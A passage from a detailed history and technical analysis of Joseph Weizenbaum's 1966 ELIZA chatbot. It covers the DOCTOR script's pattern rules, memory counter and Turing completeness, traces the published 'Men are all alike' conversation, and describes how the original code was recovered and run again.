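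ELIZA first tries the LIKE entry's pattern (0 (*AM IS ARE WAS) 0 LIKE 0), which matches a form of "to be" somewhere before "like" and links to DIT. The next pattern is (0), which matches anything and has NEWKEY as its only template. The scan turns "I like my job" into YOU LIKE YOUR JOB, which contains no form of "to be", so ELIZA drops LIKE and takes the next keyword, I. None of the specific patterns under I matches, so ELIZA uses that keyword's catch-all pattern and replies YOU SAY YOU LIKE YOUR JOB.

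The test is crude. "She is sure I like her" would also get the reply IN WHAT WAY, because it has a form of "to be" before "like".

NEWKEY can also come at the end of a list of templates. The list for DREAM has four questions about dreams, then NEWKEY, so on the fifth mention of a dream ELIZA responds to another keyword in the sentence, if there is one. The recovered code has neither NEWKEY nor PRE.

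### Comparison with regular expressions

Programmers today would probably write ELIZA's patterns as regular expressions, a notation for describing strings of characters that most programming languages support, and many modern versions of ELIZA probably use them. In *eliza 2.0.1*, a version for the language Rust, the catch-all under "sorry" is (.+), where the dot stands for any character and the plus sign for one or more of them. Weizenbaum himself compared ELIZA's patterns with those of COMIT, an earlier language for processing text, which used a dollar sign where ELIZA used a 0.

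The pattern (0 I 0 YOU) corresponds to this regular expression:

```
^(.*?)\bI\b(.*?)\bYOU$
```

The signs ^ and $ mark the start and end of the text, so the expression has to match all of it. Each (.*?) stands for a 0. The question mark makes it match as few characters as possible, which fits Weizenbaum's account that a pattern matches the first occurrence of a word. Without the question marks, the expression would match the last I in the sentence.

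The regular expression needs \b to mark the edge of a word because it works on characters. ELIZA's patterns work on a list of words, so they don't need it. Without \b, the expression would match the I at the start of IT in IT SEEMS THAT I HATE YOU, and the reply would begin WHY DO YOU THINK I T SEEMS. ELIZA also numbers every element of a pattern, including the fixed words, so HATE is part 3. In the regular expression, HATE is part 2 because only the elements in parentheses are numbered.

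A regular expression can match anything that an ELIZA pattern can, although it would have to spell out all the words behind a tag. It can also require "very" to appear any number of times in a row with nothing in between, which Weizenbaum's notation can't express in a single pattern. An ELIZA script can still do it with two patterns and PRE.

### Loops

PRE rewrites the text and then follows a link, and nothing stops that link from pointing back to the entry it came from. DOCTOR contains no such loop, but a script could have this entry:

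```
(VERY
  ((0 VERY VERY 0)  (PRE (1 VERY 4) (=VERY)))
  ((0 VERY 0)       (HOW 3 EXACTLY)))
```

Suppose a user types "very very very tired". The upper pattern matches, PRE replaces the first two VERYs with one, and ELIZA returns to the top of the entry with VERY VERY TIRED. The upper pattern matches again, leaving VERY TIRED. This time only the lower pattern matches, and ELIZA replies HOW TIRED EXACTLY. If the input had ten VERYs, ELIZA would make nine replacements. The number of steps depends on the input, not on the length of the script. A chain of ordinary links cannot do this.

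Loops like this are enough to make ELIZA Turing complete, meaning that a suitable script can make it carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Hay reports that he helped show this for the 1966 version on the page for his reconstruction, *Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 ELIZA recreated in C++*. He also provides several scripts that turn ELIZA into a Turing machine.

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing used to define computation. It reads symbols one at a time from a tape and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table specifies which symbol to write in place of the old one, whether to move one step left or right, and which state to enter next. Such a machine can do anything that a modern computer can, only far more slowly. Showing that a system can imitate any Turing machine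 is enough to prove that it is Turing complete.

ELIZA's rules have everything this requires. The text can serve as the tape, with one word for each symbol, and an extra word can show both the state and the position. Take the text A B RED A B, in which the machine is in a state called RED and is reading the A just after that word. Suppose the table says that in this situation it should write B, move right and go into the state GREEN. In a script, RED would be a keyword with this rule:

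```
((0 RED A 0)  (PRE (1 B GREEN 4) (=GREEN)))
```

The text becomes A B B GREEN B, and ELIZA continues with the rules under GREEN. To move left instead, the rule has to pick up the word before RED, for which the notation for exactly one word is useful:

```
((0 1 RED A 0)  (PRE (1 GREEN 2 B 5) (=GREEN)))
```

This turns the original text into A GREEN B B B. If the machine runs off the end of the tape, another rule can add a word that stands for a blank, so the tape can grow as long as memory allows. If a state has an ordinary template instead of PRE, the machine stops and prints the answer. Any table of instructions can be translated into these few kinds of rules.

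A script that can compute anything can also run forever, so the browser version of Hay's reconstruction stops after 500 transformations unless the user changes the limit. ELIZA Archaeology gives Turing machines as the reason for this limit. DOCTOR stays far below it because the script's links never form a loop.

Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that writing a script was "a kind of programming act", and a year later he compared ELIZA to an interpreter. The result shows that both descriptions are literally true. It doesn't make DOCTOR any cleverer, and the computation would have little input beyond the sentence the user has just typed. Weizenbaum noted that ELIZA discards each input after replying, except for the few remarks it stores with the MEMORY rules.

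## What does ELIZA say when it finds no keyword?

"She never asks first" contains none of DOCTOR's keywords, so ELIZA has no pattern to try on it. Usually it prints a stock remark that fits almost any input, taken from a list called NONE. Occasionally it prints a reworded copy of something the user typed earlier, which it stored with the MEMORY rule. The fourth technical problem on Weizenbaum's list was how to respond "intelligently" (again his quotation marks) without a keyword.

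### Stock remarks

Every script must have an entry called NONE. It looks like the entry for a keyword, but ELIZA uses it only when it has no keyword left to try. Its one pattern is (0), and its templates contain no numbers, so nothing from the user's sentence can appear in the reply.

DOCTOR has four remarks for input with no keyword. It starts with I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY and then uses PLEASE GO ON. The other two are WHAT DOES THAT SUGGEST TO YOU and DO YOU FEEL STRONGLY ABOUT DISCUSSING SUCH THINGS. ELIZA uses all four in turn, like any other templates.

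ELIZA sometimes uses NONE even when the sentence contains a word from the script. In "They like music", the rules for LIKE end in NEWKEY and the sentence has no other keyword to try, so ELIZA gives a stock remark. The same happens with "Mother phoned", because the entry for MOTHER has a family tag but no rules. At the start of a conversation with this script, ELIZA would answer "Mother phoned" with I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY, but "My mother phoned" with TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY.

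When a sentence contains a keyword but matches none of its patterns, as with "He can swim", Weizenbaum's recovered code has four more replies: PLEASE CONTINUE, HMMM, GO ON , PLEASE and I SEE. They are in the program itself, not the script, so ELIZA would print them in English even when running a German script. A comment in the code labels this part "SCRIPT ERROR EXIT", but users would have had no way to tell that the script had failed, because the replies sounded like a therapist listening politely.

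### Storing a remark

Weizenbaum wrote that the MEMORY rule makes ELIZA "respond more spectacularly" when it has no keyword. A script names one ordinary keyword for the rule, and in DOCTOR it is MY. He didn't explain the choice, but people often say "my" about things that matter to them, such as a mother or a job, and a therapist might return to those.

Whenever MY is the top keyword, ELIZA does two things. It replies using the normal rules under MY, and it also makes a second, reworded copy of the sentence, which it doesn't print. If the user types "My sister borrowed the car", the visible reply is TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. Meanwhile, ELIZA applies this rule to the same text:

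```
(0 YOUR 0 = EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR 3)
```

The pattern comes before the equals sign, and the template comes after it. Part 3 is SISTER BORROWED THE CAR, so ELIZA stores EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR SISTER BORROWED THE CAR. It can later print this reply unchanged.

ELIZA doesn't store a remark containing MY if another keyword in it ranks higher. It doesn't store "My computer broke", for example, because COMPUTER outranks MY. It's unclear whether it would store "It was my brother". WAS has the same rank as MY and comes first, so ELIZA tries it first, but the rules for WAS end in NEWKEY, which passes the sentence to MY. Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA stores a remark when MY is the highest-ranking keyword, which suggests it wouldn't store this one. But he also wrote that NEWKEY restarts the process as if the scan had just finished, which suggests it would. The recovered code doesn't resolve the question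 because it has no NEWKEY.

The stored copy also leaves out everything before "my". If the user types "I doubt my sister borrowed the car", MY outranks I, and ELIZA again stores EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR SISTER BORROWED THE CAR, which is nearly the opposite of what the user said.

### Choosing the template

DOCTOR has four MEMORY templates, all with the same pattern, so the choice affects only the wording. According to the 1966 paper, ELIZA picks one "randomly". In the recovered code, the choice depends on the last word of the input. ELIZA applies the hash function it also uses to look up keywords, but here the result is a two-bit number, from 0 to 3. ELIZA adds 1 to get the template number.

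| Number | Template | A last word that selects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | LETS DISCUSS FURTHER WHY YOUR 3 | today |
| 2 | EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR 3 | car |
| 3 | BUT YOUR 3 | dog |
| 4 | DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR 3 | here |

The hash function treats the characters of a word as one binary number, squares it and takes digits from the middle of the result. When it takes seven digits instead of two, it gives the number Weizenbaum published for "always". The result doesn't depend on the word's meaning. "My sister borrowed the car" gets the second template, but adding "today" to the end would select the first, and ELIZA would store LETS DISCUSS FURTHER WHY YOUR SISTER BORROWED THE CAR TODAY.

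ELIZA chooses the template after it has replaced words and cut the sentence down to one phrase, so if the user types "My boss hates me", the last word is YOU. ELIZA uses that word to select the third template, so every stored remark that ended in "me" begins with BUT YOUR. It splits words of more than six letters into pieces of up to six letters and uses only the last piece, so it treats "yesterday" as DAY.

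Weizenbaum may have used "randomly selected" to mean "selected by hashing" rather than chosen by chance. Earlier in the same paper, he says that ELIZA's keywords are "randomized (hashed)", using the two words as synonyms. The number of MEMORY templates also suggests that the published version still used hashing. Weizenbaum wrote that a script had to supply exactly four, without giving a reason. A hash of two binary digits has four possible values, which would explain the requirement.

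### The counter

When an input has no keyword, ELIZA only sometimes brings back a stored remark. The 1966 paper says this happens only when "a certain counting mechanism is in a particular state", but it doesn't describe the mechanism or the state. The notes in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* identify the mechanism as a variable called LIMIT, which repeatedly counts from 1 to 4.

LIMIT is 1 when the program starts, and ELIZA adds 1 every time the user enters something, before it looks for keywords. LIMIT is therefore 2 at the first input, 3 at the second and 4 at the third. ELIZA can print a stored remark only when LIMIT is 4, which happens at the third input, the seventh, the eleventh and so on. In outline, the procedure is as follows:

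```
counter = 1
memories = empty

for each input:
    if counter is 4, set it to 1; otherwise add 1
    scan the input for keywords

    if there is no keyword:
        if counter is 4 and memories is not empty:
            print the oldest memory and delete it
        else:
            print the next NONE remark
    else:
        if the top keyword is MY:
            choose a template by the last word
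            add the reworded input to the end of memories
        reply by the rules of the top keyword
```

The counter advances with every input, including those with keywords and the plus sign that a user of the recovered version types to start editing the script. It also determines which of four replies ELIZA prints when it hits a script error. "He can swim" would get HMMM as the first input of a conversation and I SEE as the third.

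Weizenbaum didn't say why he included a counter. Without one, ELIZA would bring up a stored remark at the first input with no keyword, often right after the user made the remark. The counter makes this less common but doesn't prevent it. If the user types "My sister borrowed the car" as the second input and "Without asking" as the third, ELIZA replies EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR SISTER BORROWED THE CAR, even though the user said it only one input before.

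Remarks can also wait a long time. If the third input contains a keyword, ELIZA responds to that keyword, and the stored remark waits until at least the seventh input. ELIZA can store a remark at every input but can release at most one every four inputs, always the oldest first. If a user says "my" often, the list therefore grows, and the remarks ELIZA returns come from further and further back in the conversation.

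### Why the replies are repeatable

The supposedly random choice and the unexplained counter made it hard to rebuild ELIZA faithfully. In *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, Hay writes that he wanted to see what people had seen in 1966, but it seemed impossible to know whether a conversation with a copy would match the original. A copy that followed Weizenbaum's paper exactly could still make a different remark at a different time. The recovered code removed both uncertainties once Hay's group had also found the hash function.

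The recovered program uses no randomness, so two users who start ELIZA with the same script and type the same sentences in the same order will get the same replies. This is why ELIZA Archaeology can say its browser version should reply exactly as the 1966 program did.

An extra "yes" early in a conversation shifts LIMIT by one for every later input, so it can change which of those inputs bring back a stored remark. ELIZA doesn't otherwise use the "yes" after replying to it.

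Weizenbaum added NEWKEY between the recovered version and the published one, so he could also have changed the counter or the choice of template. A change to the choice of template is unlikely, given the requirement for exactly four templates and Hay's finding that the MEMORY and NONE entries are the same in the published script and both earlier drafts. There is less evidence that the counter stayed the same, because the paper's description would fit many others, such as one that counted to five.

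### A worked example

The following conversation uses the published DOCTOR script and the counter from the recovered code. The last column shows the remarks in storage after each reply, shortened to their subjects.

| Input | Counter | Top keyword | Reply | In storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. My sister borrowed the car | 2 | MY | TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY | sister |
| 2. She never asks first | 3 | none | I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY | sister |
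| 3. It rained all weekend | 4 | none | EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR SISTER BORROWED THE CAR | nothing |
| 4. My landlord raised the rent | 1 | MY | YOUR LANDLORD RAISED THE RENT | landlord |
| 5. It starts in March | 2 | none | PLEASE GO ON | landlord |
| 6. I found a second job | 3 | I | YOU SAY YOU FOUND A SECOND JOB | landlord |

On the first input, ELIZA stores the remark about the sister, using the second template because the sentence ends in "car". The second input has no keyword, but the counter is at 3, so ELIZA uses the first NONE remark. The third input has no keyword either, but the counter is now at 4, so ELIZA prints the stored remark and deletes it.

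ELIZA stores a new remark at the fourth input. "Rent" selects the fourth template, so the stored text is DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR LANDLORD RAISED THE RENT. ELIZA can't use this remark at the fifth input because the counter is at 2, and ELIZA answers the sixth input from the rules under I. It will ask about the landlord at the seventh input if that input has no keyword, and otherwise at the eleventh at the earliest.

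ELIZA uses a stored remark only when it finds no keyword, the counter is at 4 and something is in storage. It does not choose the remark to suit what the user has just typed. At the third input, it would have printed the same sentence about the sister in response to anything without a keyword, whether the user had mentioned rain, a football match or a death.

Here, the reply is puzzling because rain has no obvious connection with the car. If the user had typed the second and third sentences in the opposite order, ELIZA would have answered "It rained all weekend" with the stock remark and "She never asks first" with EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR SISTER BORROWED THE CAR. It would have seemed to know who "she" was and what she hadn't asked for. The same mechanism produced the last reply in Weizenbaum's published conversation, where ELIZA answers the single word "Bullies" by bringing up the boyfriend.

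## How was the published 1966 conversation produced?

The conversation that starts with "Men are all alike" has fifteen inputs, each followed by a reply. Weizenbaum called it "typical" in the 1966 paper. ELIZA used keyword rules to produce the first fourteen replies and took the last one from storage. Readers can work out the first fourteen from the script at the end of the paper if they also treat BUT as the end of a phrase. For the fifteenth, they also need the recovered code, which contains the counter and the method for choosing a MEMORY template.

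The table gives the whole trace. The number after each keyword is its rank. "1st", "2nd" and so on show which of a pattern's templates ELIZA used, and "fixed" means the template contains no numbers, so ELIZA gives it as the reply unchanged.

| | Input | Top keyword | Pattern | Template | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Men are all alike. | ALIKE (10), linked to DIT | (0) | 1st, fixed | IN WHAT WAY |
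| 2 | They're always bugging us about something or other. | ALWAYS (1) | (0) | 1st, fixed | CAN YOU THINK OF A SPECIFIC EXAMPLE |
| 3 | Well, my boyfriend made me come here. | MY (2) | (0 YOUR 0) | 1st, YOUR 3 | YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE |
| 4 | He says I'm depressed much of the time. | I'M (0), then I through PRE | (0 YOU'RE 0), then (0 YOU ARE 0 (*SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0) | 1st, I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE 5 | I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED |
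| 5 | It's true. I am unhappy. | I (0) | (0 YOU ARE 0 (*SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0) | 2nd, DO YOU THINK COMING HERE WILL HELP YOU NOT TO BE 5 | DO YOU THINK COMING HERE WILL HELP YOU NOT TO BE UNHAPPY |
| 6 | I need some help, that much seems certain. | I (0) | (0 YOU (*WANT NEED) 0) | 1st, WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT 4 | WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT SOME HELP |
| 7 | Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother. | MY (2) | (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0) | 1st, fixed | TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY |
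| 8 | My mother takes care of me. | MY (2) | (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0) | 2nd, WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5 | WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU |
| 9 | My father. | MY (2) | (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0) | 3rd, YOUR 4 | YOUR FATHER |
| 10 | You are like my father in some ways. | LIKE (10), linked to DIT | (0 (*AM IS ARE WAS) 0 LIKE 0), then (0) | 2nd, fixed | WHAT RESEMBLANCE DO YOU SEE |
| 11 | You are not very aggressive but I think … | YOU (0) | (0 I ARE 0) | 1st, WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4 | WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE |
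| 12 | You don't argue with me. | YOU (0) | (0 I 0 YOU) | 1st, WHY DO YOU THINK I 3 YOU | WHY DO YOU THINK I DON'T ARGUE WITH YOU |
| 13 | You are afraid of me. | YOU (0) | (0 I ARE 0) | 2nd, DOES IT PLEASE YOU TO BELIEVE I AM 4 | DOES IT PLEASE YOU TO BELIEVE I AM AFRAID OF YOU |
| 14 | My father is afraid of everybody. | MY (2) | (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0) | 4th, WHAT ELSE COMES TO MIND WHEN YOU THINK OF YOUR 4 | WHAT ELSE COMES TO MIND WHEN YOU THINK OF YOUR FATHER |
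| 15 | Bullies. | none | MEMORY rule (0 YOUR 0), applied at input 3 | 4th, DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR 3 | DOES THAT HAVE … YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE |

### From "alike" to "help"

"Men are all alike" contains two keywords, ARE with a rank of 0 and ALIKE with a rank of 10, so ALIKE goes on top of the keystack. The entry for ALIKE only links to DIT, whose first reply is IN WHAT WAY. If the two words had the same rank, ELIZA would have responded to ARE, because it comes first, and replied DID YOU THINK THEY MIGHT NOT BE ALL ALIKE.

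In the third input, ELIZA deletes "Well" at the comma, which doesn't affect the reply because the template YOUR 3 leaves out anything before "my". BOYFRIEND has no family tag, so the first pattern under MY doesn't match and the second one returns the whole sentence. If the woman had typed "brother" instead of "boyfriend", ELIZA would have replied TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. Since MY is the top keyword, ELIZA also stores a reworded copy of the sentence. The last word, HERE, selects the fourth MEMORY template for this copy.

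ELIZA uses PRE to handle "He says I'm depressed much of the time". The scan turns I'M into YOU'RE, and the entry for I'M drops "He says" and rewrites the rest as YOU ARE DEPRESSED MUCH OF THE TIME before passing it to the rules under I. The woman was reporting her boyfriend's opinion, but ELIZA replies as if it were her own.

ELIZA deletes "It's true" when it reaches the period, which leaves YOU ARE UNHAPPY. The keywords I and AM both have rank 0, so ELIZA chooses I because it came first. If it had chosen AM, the reply would have been WHY DO YOU SAY 'AM'. The pattern with the four unhappy words now matches for the second time. The keyword was I'M the first time and I the second, but both led to the same entry, so they shared a counter. ELIZA therefore uses the second template and asks whether coming here will help. With separate counters, it would have said it was sorry twice in a row.

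The comma does matter in the sixth input. ELIZA has already found the keyword I when it reaches the comma, so it deletes "that much seems certain". Without that deletion, the reply would have ended with SOME HELP, THAT MUCH SEEMS CERTAIN.

### The parents and the therapist

In the seventh input, the keyword MY outranks both PERHAPS and I. Without MY's higher rank, ELIZA would have responded to PERHAPS with YOU DON'T SEEM QUITE CERTAIN. The family pattern matches three times in a row, so ELIZA uses the pattern's first three reply templates. The second template repeats everything after "mother", and the third repeats only the family word, so "My father" gets the reply YOUR FATHER.

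"You are like my father in some ways" contains four keywords, and LIKE has the highest rank. Because a form of "to be" comes before "like", ELIZA follows the link to DIT. It already used the first reply there nine inputs earlier, in response to "alike", so this time it uses the second, WHAT RESEMBLANCE DO YOU SEE. If ELIZA had used MY instead, it would have asked what else came to mind about her father, a question it asked four inputs later.

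The next three inputs are all about ELIZA, and YOU is the top keyword in each. ELIZA cuts the first at BUT, so it never processes her claim that it doesn't want her to notice something. "You don't argue with me" becomes I DON'T ARGUE WITH YOU, which has no ARE and so matches (0 I 0 YOU) instead. "You are afraid of me" matches the earlier pattern, (0 I ARE 0), and ELIZA uses that pattern's second template.

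When two keywords have the same rank, ELIZA uses the one that comes first. Weizenbaum considered "everybody" an important word, but the published script gives it the same rank as MY, which comes first in "My father is afraid of everybody". If the woman had typed "Everybody frightens my father", ELIZA would have replied REALLY, EVERYBODY. Her actual sentence triggers the fourth and last family template. After another remark of this kind, ELIZA would have repeated TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY.

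### "Bullies"

The last input has no keyword, so the reply depends on the counter and any stored remarks. By this point ELIZA has stored five remarks, from inputs 3, 7, 8, 9 and 14. It did not store the remark comparing ELIZA to her father, because LIKE outranked MY. The remark about the boyfriend is the oldest, so ELIZA retrieves it first. The other four stay in storage, including BUT YOUR MOTHER TAKES CARE OF YOU.

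The counter in the recovered code allows ELIZA to use a stored remark at inputs 3, 7, 11 and 15 of this conversation. ELIZA didn't use one at the first three because each of those inputs had a keyword. The fifteenth input, "Bullies", had none, so ELIZA used a stored remark. If the woman had typed "Bullies" one input sooner or later, ELIZA would have replied I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY.

The conversation is some evidence that Weizenbaum kept this counter in the published version. An otherwise identical counter that ran to five would have gone back to 1 at the fifteenth input, "Bullies", and ELIZA would have answered with a stock remark. The choice of template also agrees with the older code. Each agreement had about a one in four chance of being a coincidence.

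### Checking the trace

Hay's reconstruction gives the printed replies to all fifteen inputs, according to *Other Eliza-Like Programs*, a catalog of ELIZA's imitators. ELIZA Archaeology has added a command to the browser version, `*cacm`, that replays the conversation. But Hay could test his program against this conversation, so the agreement shows only that the published rules, with the counter and the choice of template from the recovered code, are enough to produce the replies.

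Running Weizenbaum's own code is a better check of how the conversation was produced. Lane and colleagues ran the recovered program on the published script, with some misprints corrected, and it reproduced the printed conversation except at inputs 4 and 10. At those inputs, the script relies on PRE and on a link in place of a template, and the recovered program is an older version that supports neither.

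The script also helps to resolve small differences between copies of the conversation. *Eliza, Part 1* (2011) prints YOU BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. An online transcription of Weizenbaum's paper adds question marks to the first two replies and has WHAT ELSE COMES TO YOUR MIND. The program can't have produced these variants, because the script's templates don't contain them.

### Could it be an excerpt?

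The trace also contains no sign that Weizenbaum shortened a longer session. ELIZA works through each pattern's templates in order, so a cut would usually leave a gap. But the family pattern's first four templates appear in order, as do DIT's first two, and every other pattern in the conversation starts with its first.

Some inputs could still have been cut from the conversation, but only if they used other patterns and their number was a multiple of four. Otherwise "Bullies" would have come at the wrong point in the count. The simpler explanation is that the printed text is complete, and that someone started ELIZA and typed these fifteen inputs in this order.

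It would also have been hard to make up all the replies. Most are easy to work out by hand, as the table shows. But to find the right template for the boyfriend remark without his computer, Weizenbaum would have had to square the number that stands for HERE and pick two binary digits from the middle.

### The earlier drafts

None of this means that a visitor to MIT typed those fifteen inputs spontaneously. Berry and Ciston (2024), who were trying to identify the woman, found other versions of the conversation in Weizenbaum's archive and in print. They compared one passage, in which ELIZA's replies are the same every time and the woman's lines are not:

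| Version | After I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED | After DO YOU THINK COMING HERE WILL HELP YOU NOT TO BE UNHAPPY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Archive, March 22, 1965 | He's right. I am unhappy. | Perhaps I could learn to get along with father. |
| A 1965 text and a Project MAC report | he's right. i am unhappy | i need some help, that much is clear |
| The 1966 paper | It's true. I am unhappy. | I need some help, that much seems certain. |

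Berry and Ciston cite the report from Project MAC, the MIT research program that supported ELIZA, under 1966, but the title they give covers 1966–67. If the later date is right, the older wording was still circulating after the paper had replaced it. Weizenbaum kept the paper's wording of this passage in his 1967 article and his 1976 book.

Two of the changes are in words that ELIZA discards. It deletes either "He's right" or "It's true" at the period, and it deletes everything after the comma in the line about help. Weizenbaum could have made both changes by hand, and the printed replies would still have been correct. The changes look like stylistic edits. "It's true" is slightly less deferential to the boyfriend than "He's right", though we can't tell whether Weizenbaum intended that.

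With the published script, "Perhaps I could learn to get along with father" would get the reply YOU DON'T SEEM QUITE CERTAIN. The 1966 line has "my mother" instead of "father", and the added "my" triggers ELIZA's reply about the family.

Berry and Ciston also report that the March version doesn't mention a mother. Adding her must have affected the rest of the conversation. Without inputs 7 and 8 of the published text, ELIZA would answer "My father" with TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY, and the remark about his being afraid of everybody with WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY IS AFRAID OF EVERYBODY. "Bullies" would be the thirteenth input and would get a stock remark, so the ending would be lost. Someone must have run the conversation again or worked out the later replies afresh, because Weizenbaum couldn't have produced them by just writing the mother into an old printout.

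The woman's answer to DOES IT PLEASE YOU TO BELIEVE I AM AFRAID OF YOU also differs between the versions. In the 1966 version, she says her father is afraid of everybody, which sets up her later reply, "Bullies".

According to Hay, Weizenbaum also changed the program between March and September 1965, adding PRE and the links used in place of templates. The published script needs both to produce this conversation, so any run in which that script gave all fifteen replies must date from after March. The March text already has the reply I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED. If the recovered version produced it, either the woman's line or the entry for I'M was different at that time, or Weizenbaum edited the reply.

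### One session or several?

Berry and Ciston conclude that Weizenbaum tidied the conversation before publication and probably drew on several conversations for it. They base this partly on archived transcripts that he edited by hand. Shrager, who found the first of these, said that many of the conversations in the folders had such edits. A note in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* says the published conversation was "almost certainly constructed for the paper", or else was a real one that he greatly cleaned up.

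The drafts are strong evidence that Weizenbaum cleaned up the conversation. They are weaker evidence that he combined several people's conversations, since one person, or Weizenbaum himself, could have typed different lines on different days. Berry and Ciston suggest that some of the material may have come from the psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, who published a slightly similar exchange in 1967. Someone mentions being depressed in both, but the hospital's program answers "Would you tell me more about these feelings", which is not one of DOCTOR's replies.

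The woman's lines changed several times across the drafts, while the trace shows that ELIZA's printed replies are what the program would have produced. Weizenbaum seems to have revised her lines over some months and then run the final version through ELIZA. He may have started from a real visitor's conversation and kept some of her lines, but if so, no one has shown which ones.

Calling the conversation "typical" is therefore generous. Only one of the fifteen inputs has no keyword, and it comes when ELIZA has a stored remark to use. The four stock remarks never appear, no template comes up twice, and no keyword fails to match. The conversation also demonstrates nearly all the main devices the paper goes on to explain, including links, ranks, tags, PRE and the MEMORY rule, and leaves out only NEWKEY and the NONE entry. A real user could have produced such a conversation by luck, but an author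 who needed an example for a technical paper had good reason to arrange it.

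## Does the recovered program match the published description?

The recovered program mostly matches the published description. The two replies that Lane and colleagues failed to reproduce depend on features that Weizenbaum added later. The program also contains a way to teach ELIZA new rules, a feature the 1966 paper mentions only in passing.

### How copies replaced the original

Weizenbaum followed the custom of his time when he left the code out of his paper. In *The History and Mystery Of Eliza*, Shrager told the podcaster Adam Gordon Bell that computer scientists prided themselves on publishing the algorithm and leaving the programming to others.

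Cosell, who wrote the first Lisp version, was looking for a way to learn the language when he read the paper and thought, "I bet I could write something to do that." His employer went on to build the ARPANET's hardware and software, which helped his program spread, while the IBM 7094 that ran Weizenbaum's ELIZA was never on the network. Even at MIT, many students met Cosell's version on computers a few floors away from the original. According to ELIZAGEN, the AI laboratory's system at one point answered users with ELIZA's replies unless they put a colon before their commands.

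Most people who knew anything about the code thought Weizenbaum had written ELIZA in Lisp. His paper made this mistake easy, because lists in SLIP, which he actually used, have the same nested parentheses as lists in Lisp. Anyone who skimmed the paper saw a long script that looked like Lisp and no program in any other language.

Shrager wrote his BASIC version in 1973, when he was about 13, after reading some of ELIZA's conversations. Years later he sent it to *Creative Computing*, where Steve North rewrote it for the BASIC that home computers used. North warned readers that it was "an inferior imitation of the original", and *Eliza, Part 1* points out that his version had to run in 16 K of memory. North's version came out in the same year as the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, whose owners wanted programs to type in. Shrager says he can recognize its descendants because they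 all have 36 responses, like his.

One early version left MIT by another route. Jeff Barnett, who worked at the research contractor SDC, recalls in a note on *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* that a colleague moved "the original Eliza" to an SDC computer in the mid-1960s. But someone later adapted that version to run under a new Lisp system, which suggests that it, too, was a rewrite.

### The printout

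When Berry led a discussion of ELIZA's code in 2016, it became clear that nobody had the code. According to *Reading ELIZA*, a research librarian gave Marino a lead on a box among Weizenbaum's papers at MIT, and Berry told Shrager that the code might be in the archive. The pandemic ruled out a visit, so the archivist Myles Crowley opened the box under an overhead camera during a video call. The box was labeled "Computer Conversations", and the program was in the first folder.

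Sources disagree about the year of the find. Hay gives 2020, which fits Shrager's remark in a July 2022 podcast that the original work was two years old. However, 2021 is more likely, because Shrager described the find as recent when he announced it on May 23, 2021, and in late March of that year Hay was still defending a detail of his own version of ELIZA using only the wording of the 1966 paper.

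The ELIZA listing is 411 lines long and has no comments. Two drafts of DOCTOR, which Weizenbaum numbered 102 and 100, are on the same continuous sheet of paper. Hay thinks 102 is the older one, despite its number. The keyword WHAT has three replies in 102 and nine in 100. Draft 100 also adds HOW and WHEN, which link to WHAT. One reply in 102, DON'T YOU KNOW, is outside any entry, where ELIZA expects a new keyword. Weizenbaum moved it to the right place in 100, so Hay is puzzled that he printed the faulty draft at all.

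The listing did not include the two SLIP functions that match patterns and assemble replies, which handle most of ELIZA's processing. Shrager's group found them in the archive in 2022, along with the hash function, and Shrager and Berry found more of SLIP on a visit in 2023.

### Running it again

The group could read the code but did not know whether it worked. It might have been a draft full of errors. Shrager told Live Science that the only way to find out was to try it (*'ELIZA,' the world's 1st chatbot, was just resurrected from 60-year-old computer code*).

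ELIZA and its supporting functions came to 53 pages, or about 2,600 lines. Software for reading scanned text did badly on the faded print, so Hay and Arthur Schwarz, an expert on SLIP, typed most of the code by hand. Rupert Lane then compiled it using an emulator, a program that makes a modern computer behave like an IBM 7094. Dave Pitts had written the emulator and had CTSS running on it by the early 2000s.

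Three functions were still missing. The group replaced one with a routine from the CTSS library and wrote the other two. No manual described one of those two, LETTER, so they studied the code that calls it and concluded that it must sort characters into 14 classes. By their count, 96 percent of the code they ran is from the printouts.

On the first attempt, ELIZA read its script, printed a greeting and crashed on "Men are all alike." A missing zero in the supporting code had caused the crash. With that corrected, ELIZA ran on December 21, 2024, and replied IN WHAT WAY.

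### The two wrong replies

The group tested the program with the published script because they had no conversation known to come from either draft. The program first failed at the fourth input, "He says I'm depressed much of the time." It doesn't recognize PRE, so it printed PRE 5:$5:$ 5QZ5QZ and sometimes crashed a few inputs later. For their demonstration, the group typed "I am" instead of "I'm", which avoids PRE and lets the ordinary rules under I produce the published reply.

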